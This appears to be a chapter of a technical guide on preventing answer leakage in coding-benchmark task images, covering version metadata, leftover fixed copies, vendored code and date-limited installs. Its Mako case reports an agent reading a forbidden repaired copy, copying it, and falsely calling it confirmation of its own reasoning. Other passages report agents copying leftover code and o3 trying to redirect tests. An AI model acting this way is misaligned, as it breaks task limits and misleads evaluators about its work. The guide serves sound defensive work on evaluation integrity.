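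TODO comments usually predate the work they describe, because developers tend to delete them once the work is done. A comment in the base commit that reads "TODO: handle stations with no readings" may lead an agent directly to the right function, but it is as legitimate as the old roadmap entry. Some TODO comments come from the fix, however. For example, "TODO: also handle stations with a single reading" suggests that the code already handles stations with none. Since the two kinds look alike, the builder has to check each one against the base commit.

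In a roadmap, the text of an entry may be older than the fix while the mark beside it is newer. If *tidetable* keeps its roadmap as a checklist, the base commit contains `[ ] return an empty table when a station has no readings`, and the later tree contains the same words after `[x]`. A check that searches the base commit for the words alone would find them and pass the entry, even though the tick reveals that the fix exists. The comparison therefore has to cover the whole line.

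### Tasks whose description is a release note

Some benchmarks deliberately give the agent later text. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) contains 48 tasks from seven Python projects in which the agent must turn one release into the next. The source tree comes from the commit of the earlier release, and the task description is the release note for the later one. By default, the agent also receives the text of every issue and pull request that the note links to. Le and colleagues block internet access so that the agent cannot look up the finished code.

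Although the release note is later material, it is not contamination, because the evaluators intend the agent to read it. The scan should look for information in the image that is not in the description. A changelog that repeats the release note tells the agent nothing new, but a comment that explains how the maintainers implemented one of the changes gives away part of the answer.

The text linked from a release note needs closer attention than the note itself. In one *SWE-EVO* task, from the parallel computing library Dask, the release note has an entry about catching exceptions when Dask loads command-line extensions. In the linked pull request, the person who proposed the fix quotes line 97 of `cli.py` and suggests catching exceptions there, printing a warning and carrying on, which is close to the patch itself. Other linked texts contain almost nothing, and one is just a checklist item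 about having run the project's formatting checks.

The same example shows why builders should also check the dates of text they collect from a code host. The highest number in the release note is 10393, but one of the linked pull requests cites issue 10558. The team fetched the pull request descriptions from GitHub, so part of this one was probably written after the release. The reference is to a routine test failure and reveals nothing useful, but the scan's number step would have detected it.

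Le and colleagues tested ten models in two agent programs, with and without the linked text. The text raised the success rate in 13 of the 20 combinations, made no difference in six and lowered it in one. The average rose modestly, from about 8.3% to 11.0%. With only 48 tasks, one extra success raises a combination's rate by about two percentage points. These tasks also change 21 files on average, so a hint about one file is rarely enough to complete a task. The same hint might help far more in a task with a single bug.

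Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RoadmapBench*, also start from release documentation, but they rewrite it for the agent as a list of targets that specify function signatures, default values and error behaviour without revealing how the maintainers implemented them. They criticise *SWE-EVO* for using release notes without explicitly checking that the description and the tests agree. Le and colleagues do describe a manual check of this kind, which reduced a few hundred candidates to 48. Xu and colleagues require, more specifically, that the instruction specify every behaviour the tests examine.

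Dan and colleagues apply a similar rule, which is helpful for writing tasks from later text. A task should state any behaviour that a hidden test checks, but not how the reference patch implements it. One of their original instructions was for the agent to change the error handling around the call to `aes256Decrypt` inside `decrypt`. The revised version specifies only which error the application must report when the cryptography library fails. To validate such a revision, the team gave it to another engineer, who knew neither the old version nor the developers' fix, and kept it only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests.

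### Filtering new names out of task descriptions

Task descriptions can also be searched for newly introduced names. In the November 2026 evaluation of code graphs, Sun and colleagues asked agents to name the files that a change would touch. They ran every description through an automatic filter that removes file names, file paths, and names that the pull request introduces in the files it changes. If a description contains the target's name, they explain, an agent can find the right file with a text search, and the benchmark no longer measures how well the agent understands the project's structure.

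The evaluation builds on a protocol from March of the same year, described in *A Time-Consistent Benchmark for Repository-Level Software Engineering Evaluation* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026). A language model turns each pull request into descriptions at four levels of detail. The shortest is little more than the title, while the longest includes partial hints about the implementation. In the March trial, with more detail, the strongest model's score for naming the right files, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.30 to 0.81 on the database DragonFly and from 0.23 to 0.81 on the interface library React.

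With the filter in November, Claude Opus 4.6 working without a code graph gained much less from the same increase in detail. Its score rose from 0.34 to 0.54 on DragonFly and from 0.21 to 0.34 on React. The smaller gains would fit with names accounting for much of the benefit of a detailed description, but this evidence is only suggestive because the two trials used different sets of pull requests and nobody ran the same descriptions with and without the filter.

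The filter does not cover the repository. Filtering it was unnecessary in that evaluation because both source trees came from commits that preceded every pull request, and the agents could not read the Git logs. A builder who puts old bugs back into modern code does not have that guarantee and needs to search the files for the same names.

It is also unclear which names the filter removes. The method description mentions newly introduced names, but a summary table refers to "target symbols", which could include functions that already existed. The difference matters to anyone who copies the filter, because a user reporting a bug can know the name of an existing function, often from an error message, but could not know a name that the fix introduced.

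Even new names sometimes have to stay in the description. Sun and colleagues score only the choice of files, so a missing name cannot make a correct answer fail. But hidden tests may import the new function by name, and an agent that has never seen the name is unlikely to guess it. Dan and colleagues had to repair 119 tasks, mainly because the tests depended on behaviour, names or files that the instruction did not mention. A builder who uses the filter should therefore exempt any name that the hidden tests use directly, and put it in the task description instead of leaving the agent to find it in a later document.

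## Version strings and package metadata

A task image usually contains several records of the project's version, and the builder's tools write many of them during the image build. The version data can therefore be wrong even when the source tree is correct. Some records contain more than a version number, such as a copy of the changelog or the hash of the installed commit.

### Where an image records versions

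| Record | Typical form | How later data gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Source constant | `__version__ = "2.3.0"` | The source tree comes from the wrong commit. |
| Generated version file | `tidetable/_version.py` | A build from a later commit wrote it. |
| Installed metadata | `METADATA` in a `.dist-info` directory | Somebody installed the project from a later tree. |
| Lock file | `poetry.lock`, `package-lock.json` | An installer rewrote it during the image build. |
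| Program output | `tidetable --version` | The program prints one of the records above. |
| Image label | `org.opencontainers.image.revision` | The build pipeline filled it in. |

An agent inside the container normally can't read image labels, but it can read everything else in the table.

Comparing tree digests covers source constants and any lock file that the project tracks. It misses most generated version files because projects usually tell Git to ignore them. The *Usage* documentation for setuptools-scm, a tool that derives Python version numbers from Git, recommends ignoring these files.

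The same documentation recommends that programs read their own version from the installed metadata, so `tidetable --version` can print a number that doesn't match the source code. This happens easily with an editable install, where Python runs the code from the source directory but the metadata stays as the installer wrote it. If a builder installs *tidetable* from its newest commit in October 2026 and then checks out the base commit, the code will date from 2021 but the metadata will still date from 2026.

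Benchmarks also record the project version for each task outside the image. According to SWE-bench's *Versioning System*, a script reads this version from the project on GitHub or from a local build, and the evaluation software uses it to choose the environment and dependencies. For some projects, other scripts collect release dates from the package's website and compare them with the task's date. A mistake in the recorded version can give an old snapshot the dependencies of a newer release.

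The task description may contain versions too, because people who report bugs often paste them in. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) quotes an issue about the Python checker pylint that lists version 1.6.5 and a December 2016 build of Python 3.6.0. The test log for that task shows Python 3.9, which came out in 2020. The builder should leave such a mismatch alone, since the bug report correctly describes the user's machine.

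### What package metadata can contain

Python installers save a metadata file for every package, in a format based on email headers. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Core metadata specifications* requires only the format version, the package name and the package version. The optional Description field holds a longer text about the package, either in the headers or in the body of the file after a blank line. The specification discourages including an instruction manual in this field, but also says software should not assume a maximum size for it.

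The long description in a project's setup script becomes the Description field in its package metadata. Many projects fill this field with their README, and some append the whole changelog. There is no separate changelog field. Developers discussed one in the mailing-list thread *PEP 345* (2009), where Ben Finney objected that changelogs are often long and grow with every release.

If *tidetable* does this, installing it from the newest commit also saved every release note up to October 2026 in the package metadata. Checking out the base commit restores the old `CHANGELOG.md` but leaves the metadata copy, which includes "`render()` no longer crashes on stations with no readings". A scan for later statements therefore has to include `METADATA` files and the older `PKG-INFO` files, which some installations put in an `.egg-info` directory inside the source tree.

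A second file, `direct_url.json`, records where a package came from. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Recording the Direct URL Origin of installed distributions* requires installers to write it when the user gives an address or a path, and forbids it when the user gives only a name and a version range. For an install from a Git address, the Python Packaging User Guide's *Direct URL Data Structure* requires the full 40-character commit hash. It also allows the branch or tag that the user requested. The record for an invented project address could look like this:

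```
{
  "url": "https://example.com/tides/tidetable.git",
  "vcs_info": {
    "vcs": "git",
    "requested_revision": "main",
    "commit_id": "8b42d6f09c3e71a5d4b86f20e91c7a3358de1f64"
  }
}
```

If that commit is the fix, the agent has its exact identifier. The hash contains none of the code, so on its own it shows little more than which commit the installed package came from. It becomes much more useful if the image still has future commits or the agent can reach the internet, because the agent can then look up the patch.

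Installing from a local directory avoids recording the commit hash. The specification forbids installers from recording any commit information for a local directory, even if it is a Git checkout, so `pip install ./tidetable` saves only the path. An editable install from a Git address also leaves out the hash, but it records the path to the installer's clone of the project, which may contain the entire history and would then reveal far more than the hash.

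### How a version comes from Git tags

Many Python projects don't store a version number in their source at all. Maintainers mark each release with a Git tag such as `v2.3.0`, and a tool like setuptools-scm computes the version when somebody builds or installs the package. By default, it works as follows:

1. It runs `git describe` to find the latest version tag in the history of the current commit.
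2. It counts the commits since that tag. This number is the distance.
3. It checks whether the working files have uncommitted changes.
4. If the distance is zero and nothing has changed, the version is the tag's own number.
5. If there are later commits, it adds 1 to the last number in the tag, then appends `.dev`, the distance, a plus sign, the letter `g` for Git, and an abbreviated commit hash.
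6. If there are uncommitted changes, it also appends a date.

Suppose *tidetable* works this way, and the base commit of 4 March 2021 is 14 commits after `v2.3.0`. Its version is `2.3.1.dev14+g5e1c0a9`. The commit that merged the fix five days later is 17 commits after the tag. A builder checks out that commit, puts the bug back by hand on 12 October 2026, and installs the package without committing the change. The version is now:

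```
2.3.1.dev17+g8b42d6f.d20261012
```

The `2.3.1` in the version string shows that the tree came after release 2.3.0, though the number is only computed, and the maintainers could have called the next release 2.4.0. The `dev17` counts the commits since 2.3.0, `g8b42d6f` identifies the fix commit, and the last part shows that somebody edited the files in October 2026. An agent that sees this string next to a bug report from 2021 has good reason to suspect that the builder reversed a fix, but it won't know what the fix was unless it can look up the hash.

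The date can also appear by accident. In *Installation issue with date tag appended to version string*, a developer describes installing two packages in one automated build. The first got the version `0.8.1.dev10+g8295033`, and the second got the same string followed by `.d20231020`. Changing any tracked file before installing, even to loosen a dependency, can put the date of that change in the version.

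Projects can choose other setuptools-scm schemes, including one that always uses the tag's number unchanged, one that leaves out the hash, and one that builds the version from a calendar date. For the calendar scheme, the builder should check whether the version uses the commit date or the build date.

Source archives also need checking. A project can include a `.git_archival.txt` file with placeholders that Git replaces with the commit's full hash, date and position relative to the latest tag when it creates an archive. This information is correct in an archive of the base commit, but it identifies the fix if the archive was made from the fix commit.

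### What breaks without tags

When a builder removes the Git history, the tags go with it. The version tool then fails, or produces a version that is wrong.

According to setuptools-scm's *Configuration*, setuptools-scm stops with an error if it finds no Git directory or other source for the version, unless the project has set a fallback version. Barde (2026), in *python3-setuptools-scm*, fixes this problem for OpenEmbedded, which builds Linux distributions from downloaded source archives that lack Git data. setuptools-scm can also read the version from a `PKG-INFO` file. If the builder's files include one from a later release, the build can take that release's number without any error.

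If a repository is present but has no tags, setuptools-scm may generate a made-up version number. One developer's automated build, described in a GitHub issue, produced `0.0.post1.dev1+g0d1df5e` because it had not downloaded the tags. Requesting only the tags did not help, so the developer downloaded the complete history. According to the setuptools-scm changelog, newer releases use the project's fallback version instead of 0.0.

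Lightrun's *override version via an environment variable* reposts an issue about a different failure with another tool. Someone built the data library pandas from an archive and got the version `0+unknown`. Another package required pandas 0.24.2 or newer, so the check failed and the installer then collected the published 0.24.2 release. In a task image, the same sequence could bring in a published copy of the project the agent is supposed to repair.

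Missing tags can even stop the program from starting. A 2014 bug report from the file-storage project Tahoe-LAFS describes a clone without the right tags, in which an old version tool left the package unable to import its version file, so all use of the program failed, including its tests. A builder who sees such a failure in the empty patch check could easily mistake it for the bug.

A project's settings can also undo the builder's cleaning. When the history is incomplete, setuptools-scm normally only warns, but a project can configure it to fetch the rest automatically. If the build has network access and the repository still has its remote address, that option could download later commits into the image.

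### Supplying the version by hand

The remedy is to compute the version in a separate, complete clone and pass it to the installer. In a clean checkout of the base commit, with all tags present, these commands print the version that the original developers would have had:

```
cd /trusted/tidetable
git checkout --detach BASE
python -m setuptools_scm
```

Running the tool is safer than working out the string by hand, because `git describe` uses a different format (`v2.3.0-14-g5e1c0a9`) and the project may have its own scheme. Git considers only tags in the history of the chosen commit, so later release tags do not change the result, but a tag added to an old commit years afterwards would.

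The builder then sets the version for the installation, here without the hash:

```
SETUPTOOLS_SCM_PRETEND_VERSION_FOR_TIDETABLE=2.3.1.dev14 \
    pip install -e .
```

This variable overrides anything the tool finds in the files. Its name ends with the package's name in capitals, with each run of dots, hyphens and underscores replaced by one underscore. A general variable without the package name also exists, but setuptools-scm's *Overrides* recommends the specific one because the general one can affect other packages that use the tool. If the project's version file also records the hash or the distance, the builder can supply those through `SETUPTOOLS_SCM_PRETEND_METADATA_FOR_TIDETABLE`.

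The image recipe in *PROBE* follows this approach. It removes the original Git data, passes in the version that the snapshot would have produced, and creates a new single-commit repository after all the installation steps. For projects that use the related tool hatch-vcs, the recipe uses the general variable. It sets the variable only for the build command, so the variable does not remain in the container. An agent that reinstalls the project while working will therefore run into the missing tags again. If the task is likely to require a reinstall, it makes sense to leave the variable set, since it reveals nothing that isn't already in the metadata.

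The builder can also mount the real Git directory during the installation step without copying it into the image. Docker's build system supports this, and the setuptools-scm documentation gives the command. The builder then doesn't have to type a version, but the directory must have the base commit checked out, and the builder should confirm that the installation didn't copy anything else from it.

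### A correct version and a remembered release note

Even a correct version string can help a model that has memorized later changes to the project. In an example OpenAI describes, the hidden tests for the Django task django-14725 require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 still solved the task, along with 30 others that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

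In its reasoning, the model recalled that an `edit_only` parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and added, "Since this is 4.1 dev 2022, the code might be before introduction." It then decided to implement the parameter and predicted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. OpenAI concludes that the model had information about Django's release notes and correctly identified 4.1 as the version that introduced the parameter. In the quoted reasoning, the model is a little less certain, since it also mentions 4.2 as a possibility.

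The version matched the snapshot, because the parameter first appeared in Django 4.1 and the source tree just before the fix was a development version of 4.1. OpenAI does not report where the model got "4.1 dev 2022". The model probably read the version in the task image, since Django's development versions consist of the number of the next release, `.dev` and the time of the latest commit. But it could also have worked out the version from draft release notes in the source tree, or remembered it along with the rest of the task.

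If the model did read the version there, the version helped it place the snapshot in a history it already knew. The model remembered the name of a parameter and roughly which release added it. The version indicated that this code probably came just before that release, so adding the parameter was a sensible guess. It's hard to know how much the version mattered, because the model mentioned the parameter before the version, and a text search would have shown that the parameter was missing. OpenAI reports no run with the version hidden.

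Django's development version includes the time of the latest commit, so building a single-commit repository with a new commit made in October 2026 would change `4.1.dev2022…` to `4.1.dev2026…`. The builder can prevent this by giving the new commit the base commit's original date.

### Whether to keep, hide or invent the version

Keeping the true version is usually best. The original developers had it, and an agent may need it to do the work properly. In the scikit-learn task described earlier, the required warning names the release that will remove an argument, and a developer can choose that release only by knowing the current one. The true version gives some help to a model that remembers the project, but the Django case is a single example, and the missing requirement was the larger problem there. Adding `edit_only` to the task description would have removed the advantage of remembering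 that name.

Removing the hash and any build date is less likely to break anything, because ordinary version requirements ignore everything after the plus sign. For example, `2.3.1.dev14` satisfies the same checks as `2.3.1.dev14+g5e1c0a9`. Even the base commit's hash gives an agent with internet access an exact starting point for finding the fix, so there is little reason to keep it unless a test reads it.

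Hiding the version causes more trouble than it prevents. Deleting the metadata makes Python report that the package is not installed, and it can disable commands and plug-ins that the installer registered in the same directory. A placeholder such as `0+unknown` avoids these problems but fails minimum-version checks. Even with the version hidden, the agent can often estimate it from the latest changelog heading, the documentation or the issue text.

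An invented version number can pass every minimum-version check and still mislead the agent. If the builder labels the snapshot 9.0, the program may switch off old features or fail to work with a library that accepts only *tidetable* 2.x. The agent may also write "Added in version 9.0" in the documentation. Choosing 2.3.1 is worse, because it gives the broken code the number of the release that contains the fix.

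Tests can depend on any of these values. Some compare the program's output with the installed metadata, and others run only if a library is recent enough. If the version is unknown or invented, the test framework may skip a test of the second kind, and the skipped test can't show whether the agent fixed the bug. Some maintainers also raise the version number in the same commit as a fix. A hidden test for the new number then checks something unrelated to the bug, and in an editable install it may fail even with the reference patch, because the metadata still has the old number. The builder should remove that check from the tests.

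A failed dependency check can be evidence that a package is newer than the snapshot's cutoff. Suppose the image includes *tideplot*, a plug-in from 2023 that requires *tidetable* 2.3.1 or newer. The snapshot's version is `2.3.1.dev14`, which Python's rules place before `2.3.1`, so the check correctly fails. Raising the snapshot's version would only hide the problem, and letting the installer resolve it could replace the editable copy with a published release that already contains the fix. The builder should instead install a version of *tideplot* from before 4 March 2021.

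## Fixed copies of the project left on disk

Version strings and package metadata can show that a repaired version exists, but a repaired copy on disk gives the agent the patch itself. Builders often create such a copy by accident when they install and test the fixed project before returning the source tree to the base commit.

### Why a copy survives

*AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turns security fixes into training tasks in which an agent must reimplement a feature that the task builders removed. The builders start each task image from the fixed version of the repository, because its dependencies resolve and it builds successfully. They then roll back only the files that Git manages, so everything the build produced from the fixed code remains in the image.

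Suppose the builder of the *tidetable* task checks out the fix commit of 9 March 2021, installs the project, and runs its tests with tox, which creates a separate Python environment for testing. After the builder returns to the base commit, `tidetable/render.py` crashes again on empty stations. But `build/lib/tidetable/render.py` and the copy that tox installed under `.tox/` still contain the fix.

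The checks can easily miss a leftover copy. The tree digest still matches if the project's Git ignore rules cover both directories. The empty patch check raises an alarm only if the tests import a leftover copy and so pass with no change made. In every leaking image that Wang and colleagues examined, the tests ran the agent's own source, and the leftover copy was only a place where the agent could read the fix.

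Validation runs the hidden tests with the reference patch applied, so it can also leave material behind. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a model with reinforcement learning, lists build logs, verifier outputs, residual patches and the project's own binaries as things to remove. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also mentions cleaning repository images of artifacts that could expose the reference solution. Running validation in throwaway containers that are never saved as the task image is easier than cleaning up afterward.

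Reversing the fix can leave a copy of it on disk. When the standard `patch` program has to adjust a change to apply it, it may save a backup of the original file with the ending `.orig`. If the builder is using `patch` to remove the fix, that backup contains the repaired file.

### What each leftover contains

| Leftover | Typical location | What an agent can read |
|---|---|---|
| Build directory | `build/lib/` | The full source, with comments |
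| Installed package | `site-packages/tidetable/` | The full source, and nearby metadata that may include the changelog |
| Test-tool environment | `.tox/`, `.nox/` | An installed copy, sometimes with the archive it came from |
| Package cache | `~/.cache/pip/` | A wheel, which is a zip archive of the package |
| Python bytecode | `__pycache__/` | Names, docstrings and messages, but no comments |
| Compiled extension | `*.so` | Error messages and often function names |
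| JavaScript output | `dist/` | Working code, sometimes with the original source |

An editable install is less of a problem than an ordinary one because the rollback also changes the code that Python runs. But copies from earlier installs remain, and tox usually makes its own copy.

Python replaces outdated bytecode when it next imports the module, so running the old code once replaces some of the bytecode left by the fixed version. Bytecode remains if it was compiled for another Python version or belongs to a module that the old tree lacks. If the builder ran the hidden tests in the image, the tests' bytecode may contain the expected values and exact error messages. Extensions written in Cython, a language close to Python, are worth checking separately because they are translated into C files that quote the original lines as comments.

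Tests in JavaScript and TypeScript projects often run the compiled output instead of the source. If that output was built from the fixed code, an agent can pass without doing anything. If it was built from the broken code and nothing rebuilds it, a correct repair fails. Wang and colleagues therefore delete old output and rebuild the project before validating a task.

Models do use these copies. Besides the case in which a model copied code from `build/lib`, *Maco-RL* describes a model that took the missing code from a parallel source directory and then fixed the import errors it caused. The model was being evaluated on *FeatureBench* (2026), where agents must write a feature that the benchmark's builders have deleted.

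### The Mako case

The fullest account of an agent using such a copy comes from the security company Endor Labs, which ran agents on the SusVibes benchmark. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes a run by the coding agent Claude Code using Claude Opus 4.8. The task came from Mako, a Python library that generates text from templates, and involved the code that reads template tags.

The prompt barred the agent from looking for a fix in the Git history or on the web, or recovering an existing one in any other way.

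The agent looked through the project's `.tox` environment, imported `mako.lexer` and printed its location. It then called Python's `inspect.getsource` on `Lexer.match_tag_start`, which returned the complete repaired method from `/project/.tox/py/lib/python3.10/site-packages/mako/lexer.py`.

Immediately afterwards, the agent wrote that the installed copy "confirms the implementation I'd reasoned out independently". It explained that the pattern in the copy was safe against ReDoS, an attack in which a specially written input makes a text-matching pattern extremely slow. It then copied the method into the source file character for character, including the formatting and the comment `# identified in #366`.

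Compagna searched the earlier part of the run for the independent reasoning and found no draft or hypothesis that the copy could have confirmed. The comment alone would be weaker evidence, since a model could have remembered it from training, but the run shows the agent reading the code just before it wrote the same code. Compagna confirmed six cases of this type, including this one.

Compagna does not trace how the repaired copy got into `.tox`. It probably got there because Zhao and colleagues build SusVibes environments from the fix commit, using a setup agent that follows the project's own test configuration. If that agent created the tox environment, tox would have installed the repaired Mako there.

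A simple search of the agent's logs would also miss this method. *FeatureBench* flags runs in which an agent displays files under a path that starts with `/usr/local/lib/python` and a version number. The Mako copy was under `/project`, and the agent read it through Python without displaying it. A builder could add more patterns, but there are many ways to read a file, so removing the copy is more reliable.

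### AuraForge's removal rule

Wang and colleagues delete the project's own build output and installed copies. They leave copies that belong to a dependency, because a library that includes the same code is part of the environment and not a product of their build.

The first half of the rule is sound, although a bug-fixing task does not always require deletion. In AuraForge, any copy of the removed feature contains the answer, even one made before the security fix. In a bug-fixing task, a copy built from the base commit contains the bug and does not reveal the fix. The builder can therefore replace the fixed products with ones built from the base commit, which helps when the tests need a compiled extension. *MiMo-V2.6* keeps third-party packages in the image so that projects can rebuild without a network.

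To verify the removal, Wang and colleagues regenerate the fixed version of every file they removed code from and compare it with every file in the image. This can find copies in places nobody thought to search. They then rerun the task's tests. The security tests must still fail on the vulnerable code and pass on the fixed code, the functional results must match the published record, and the test command must not have changed.

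They do not apply a removal that breaks any of these conditions, so an artifact that the tests need stays. If the task's image still exposes the fix, they exclude the task. This leaves fewer tasks, but keeping the excluded ones would mean training on answers that an agent can read.

They do not state how closely two files must match. An exact comparison would miss bytecode, archives and any copy with a changed import line. Searching for the lines the fix added catches more altered copies, though it still misses those inside compressed files.

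### Copies inside other software

The second half of the rule is harder to defend because a dependency can also contain the fix. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this for pip, Python's standard package installer, which includes its own copy of the web library requests. They call pip the extreme case and consider removing it the only remedy, which they accept when the test command doesn't use pip.

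Vendoring means including another library's code in one's own package. pip's *Vendoring Policy* requires the copies to be released versions from the Python Package Index, with their version numbers listed in `pip/_vendor/vendor.txt`. pip changes them only slightly, for example by having the requests library import pip's own copies of other libraries.

SWE-bench includes tasks from the requests library. If such a task has an old snapshot and a recent pip, `pip/_vendor/requests/` may contain the repaired code, in a file with the same name as the one the agent has to edit. Wang and colleagues cite no run in which an agent read that copy, so this leak is possible but has not been observed.

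Each version of pip contains one particular release of requests, so a pip published before a fix to requests does not contain that fix. They therefore also overstate the risk when they write that such a fix ships inside every pip. The builder can look up the version in `vendor.txt` and compare it with the first release of requests that has the fix. If pip's copy includes the fix, installing an older pip is an alternative to removing it, provided the older one works with the image's Python.

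Deleting only the requests directory would break pip. Its policy describes how to separate all the vendored libraries from pip, but does not support separating only some. The builder would also have to supply packages of those libraries elsewhere on disk, which helps only if the supplied version of requests predates the fix.

Removing pip completely also takes some care, because Python environments normally get their own copy. Python's standard library usually includes a pip wheel too, in `ensurepip/_bundled/`, so that users can restore pip without a network. An ordinary text search does not find the copy of requests in that wheel because the wheel is compressed.

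The same risk applies to other projects. *FeatureBench* has tasks from packaging, a library for handling Python version numbers that pip also vendors. The packaging tasks require the agent to write 785 lines on average, and pip's copy might contain many of them. *FeatureBench* also has tasks from setuptools and pytest, which builders commonly install as tools for other projects.

The program that runs the agent may bring in more copies. In an audit of runs on SusVibes, Wang and colleagues found agents recovering the original package from that program's Python environment. For their own data collection, the researchers used mini-swe-agent, which installs no packages in the task's container. Other agent programs may install their packages only when a run begins, after the builder has inspected the image.

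When other software includes a copy of the project, it is more useful to check whether the copy contains the fix and whether that release of the software existed at the cutoff. A release from before the cutoff can stay, even if its authors had already made a similar repair in their copy, because the project's original developers could have read it. The builder should replace a later release that contains the fix with an older one. If no older release works and the tests need the software, the safest choice is to drop the task.

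### A system program newer than the fix

Jain describes a jq task from SWE-bench Multilingual in which the leftover copy was an ordinary system program, unrelated to the project's build. That program didn't have the bug, and the agent took this as a sign that somebody had already solved the issue.

The agent could have compiled the old source and seen the bug there. But its mistake is understandable, since running `jq` is the obvious way to check a jq bug report.

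The agent can run a working program on any input and copy the output, including exact error messages and the handling of unusual cases, without seeing the repaired source. Jain does not report that the agent used jq in this way.

Such a leak can appear without any change to the task. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, points out that SWE-bench's build files generally do not pin dependency versions. An image built before the operating system adopted the repaired jq would contain the bug, but a later rebuild would not.

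If nothing needs the system program, the builder should remove it. Otherwise, the builder can install a version from before the cutoff or compile the base commit and put that program first in the search path. Replacing the newer program is safer than putting another ahead of it in the search path, because a full path such as `/usr/bin/jq` would still reach the newer one. The same check makes sense for any project that is also a common tool, such as curl, Git or a shell.

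### An inventory for Python

The inventory should run in a container started exactly as the agent will receive it, with the agent's own program installed. These commands, run as the administrator, find most uncompressed copies:

```
# Copies with the project's name, and separate environments
find / -xdev \( -iname '*tidetable*' -o -name pyvenv.cfg \
    -o -name conda-meta \) 2>/dev/null

# Files in the project that Git ignores
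git -C /image/tidetable status --short --ignored

# Files that contain a name introduced by the fix
find / -xdev -type f -exec grep -laF 'header_only' {} + 2>/dev/null
```

The option `-xdev` keeps the search out of virtual system directories, but it also skips mounted volumes, which need a search of their own. The builder can then work through the image in this order:

1. **Search by name.** The search should cover both the package name and the import name, since they can differ. For example, Python programs import the package scikit-learn as `sklearn`. Each environment that the search finds may have its own copy.
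2. **Check the ignored files.** This shows `build/`, `.tox/`, bytecode and generated C files. Deleting everything that Git ignores is risky because the list may include a compiled extension that the tests need.
3. **Search for text from the fix.** New function names, error messages and comments work best. The search treats binary files as text, so it also covers bytecode and compiled extensions. If the fix only removed or reordered lines, there is no new text to find, and the builder has to compare each copy with the old and new versions.
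4. **Open the archives.** Wheels, `.zip` files and `.tar.gz` files hide their contents from the text search. For caches, it is usually quicker to empty them, with `pip cache purge` or the equivalent command of another installer.
5. **Check other software.** This includes pip's `vendor.txt`, directories with names such as `_vendor`, and any system program that the project itself produces.
6. **Remove or replace what contains the fix.** The builder deletes the project's own products and rebuilds those that the tests need from the base commit. Copies in other software need an older release.
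7. **Search and test again.** A rebuild can bring a copy back, for instance if the installer downloads a published release. Printing `tidetable.__file__` from inside a test run shows which copy the tests import.

The last step also guards against an agent making the tests import a newer installed copy, which CAISI saw the model o3 try without success. With that copy removed in advance, the agent would have to download one to redirect the tests.

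### Equivalent locations in other languages

The same order works for other languages, with different places to search:

| Language | Inside the project | Outside the project |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | `dist/`, `lib/`, coverage reports, `node_modules/.cache/`, a published copy of the project in `node_modules/` | `~/.npm/_cacache/`, the Yarn and pnpm caches, globally installed packages |
| Go | `vendor/`, compiled programs | The directories that `go env GOMODCACHE GOCACHE` prints, and `~/go/bin/` |
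| Java | `target/` for Maven, `build/` and `.gradle/` for Gradle | `~/.m2/repository/`, `~/.gradle/caches/` |
| Rust | `target/`, `vendor/` | `~/.cargo/registry/`, `~/.cargo/git/`, `~/.cargo/bin/` |

Even minified JavaScript may come with a source map, a file that links it to the original code and can contain that code in full. A formatter or linter project may also install a released copy of its own tool to check its source.

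Go programs can record the commit they were built from, and `go version -m` prints it. The builder can use this to identify a program made from the fixed tree, but the agent can read it too. If the agent has to work offline, it is better to remove only the project's own entries from the module cache, because emptying the whole cache would also delete the dependencies.

In Java projects, `mvn install` copies the project's own JAR files into `~/.m2/repository/`. If a project has several modules and the tests run in only one, Maven may load the others from there instead of from the source the agent edits. Some JAR files also contain other libraries under changed package names, so a search for the original package name can miss them. Method names and error messages are better search terms.

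If somebody ran `cargo doc`, a Rust project's `target/` directory may contain documentation pages with the complete source. `cargo clean` removes them along with the compiled code. Cargo can still rebuild the project offline as long as the dependencies' source remains in `~/.cargo/` or `vendor/`.

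## Installing dependencies as they stood at the cutoff

Third-party packages can describe a fix without containing any of its code. An installer normally picks the newest release the project allows, so the notes and code in that release may cover years of changes to the project the agent is supposed to repair.

The packages most likely to do this are those that work closely with the project, such as plug-ins, companion packages and downstream libraries (packages that depend on it). Their maintainers often support several versions of the project at once, so their changelogs, warnings and compatibility code record what changed and when. These packages can get into a task image because some projects use them for testing. Willison's *uv pip install --exclude-newer example* mentions that the Python library typing_extensions runs some of its automated tests against downstream packages.

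Suppose the test requirements of *tidetable* include *tidemap*, a companion package that prints tide tables next to a map, with no version given. On 4 March 2021 the newest *tidemap* was 1.1. In October 2026 the installer picks 3.0, which still supports old versions of *tidetable* and therefore contains this code:

```
if tidetable_version < (2, 3, 1):
    # render() crashes if a station has no readings.
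    # Newer versions return the header row by itself.
    text = render(station) if station.readings else HEADER
```

An agent that searches the installed packages for "no readings" learns that a fix exists, which function it concerns, and what output the hidden test requires. A workaround already in *tidemap* 1.1 would be legitimate.

Newer dependencies also break old code, which is the reason Zhang and colleagues gave for limiting dates. *TimeMachine-bench* (Fujii, Morishita and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is. The team took 6,883 Python projects whose tests passed with the dependencies of their time, then reran the tests on the same code with the dependencies of 31 July 2025. At least one test failed in 2,535 projects (36.8%). An ordinary reinstallation would probably break fewer projects, because the team also removed version limits and lock files and used a newer Python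 for the second run.

### A package index that stops at a date

In a date-limited install, the package index offers only releases published by a chosen date. The installer works as usual, so it picks the newest version available as of that date.

The Python Package Index (PyPI) records when each file was uploaded. The program pypi-timemachine runs between the installer and PyPI and leaves out every file uploaded after the chosen time. Its page on PyPI describes the procedure:

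1. Start the server with a date or an exact time in UTC, for example `pypi-timemachine 2021-03-04T12:33:02`.
2. Create a clean Python environment. pip does not replace packages that are already installed, however new they are.
3. Give pip the server's address, either with `--index-url` or through the environment variable `PIP_INDEX_URL`.
4. Install as usual. The limit also applies to the dependencies of dependencies.

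The address can also include the date, as in `http://localhost:5000/snapshot/2021-03-04/`, so one server can supply many tasks. The developers call the program alpha-quality, but Fujii and colleagues used it to build environments for thousands of projects.

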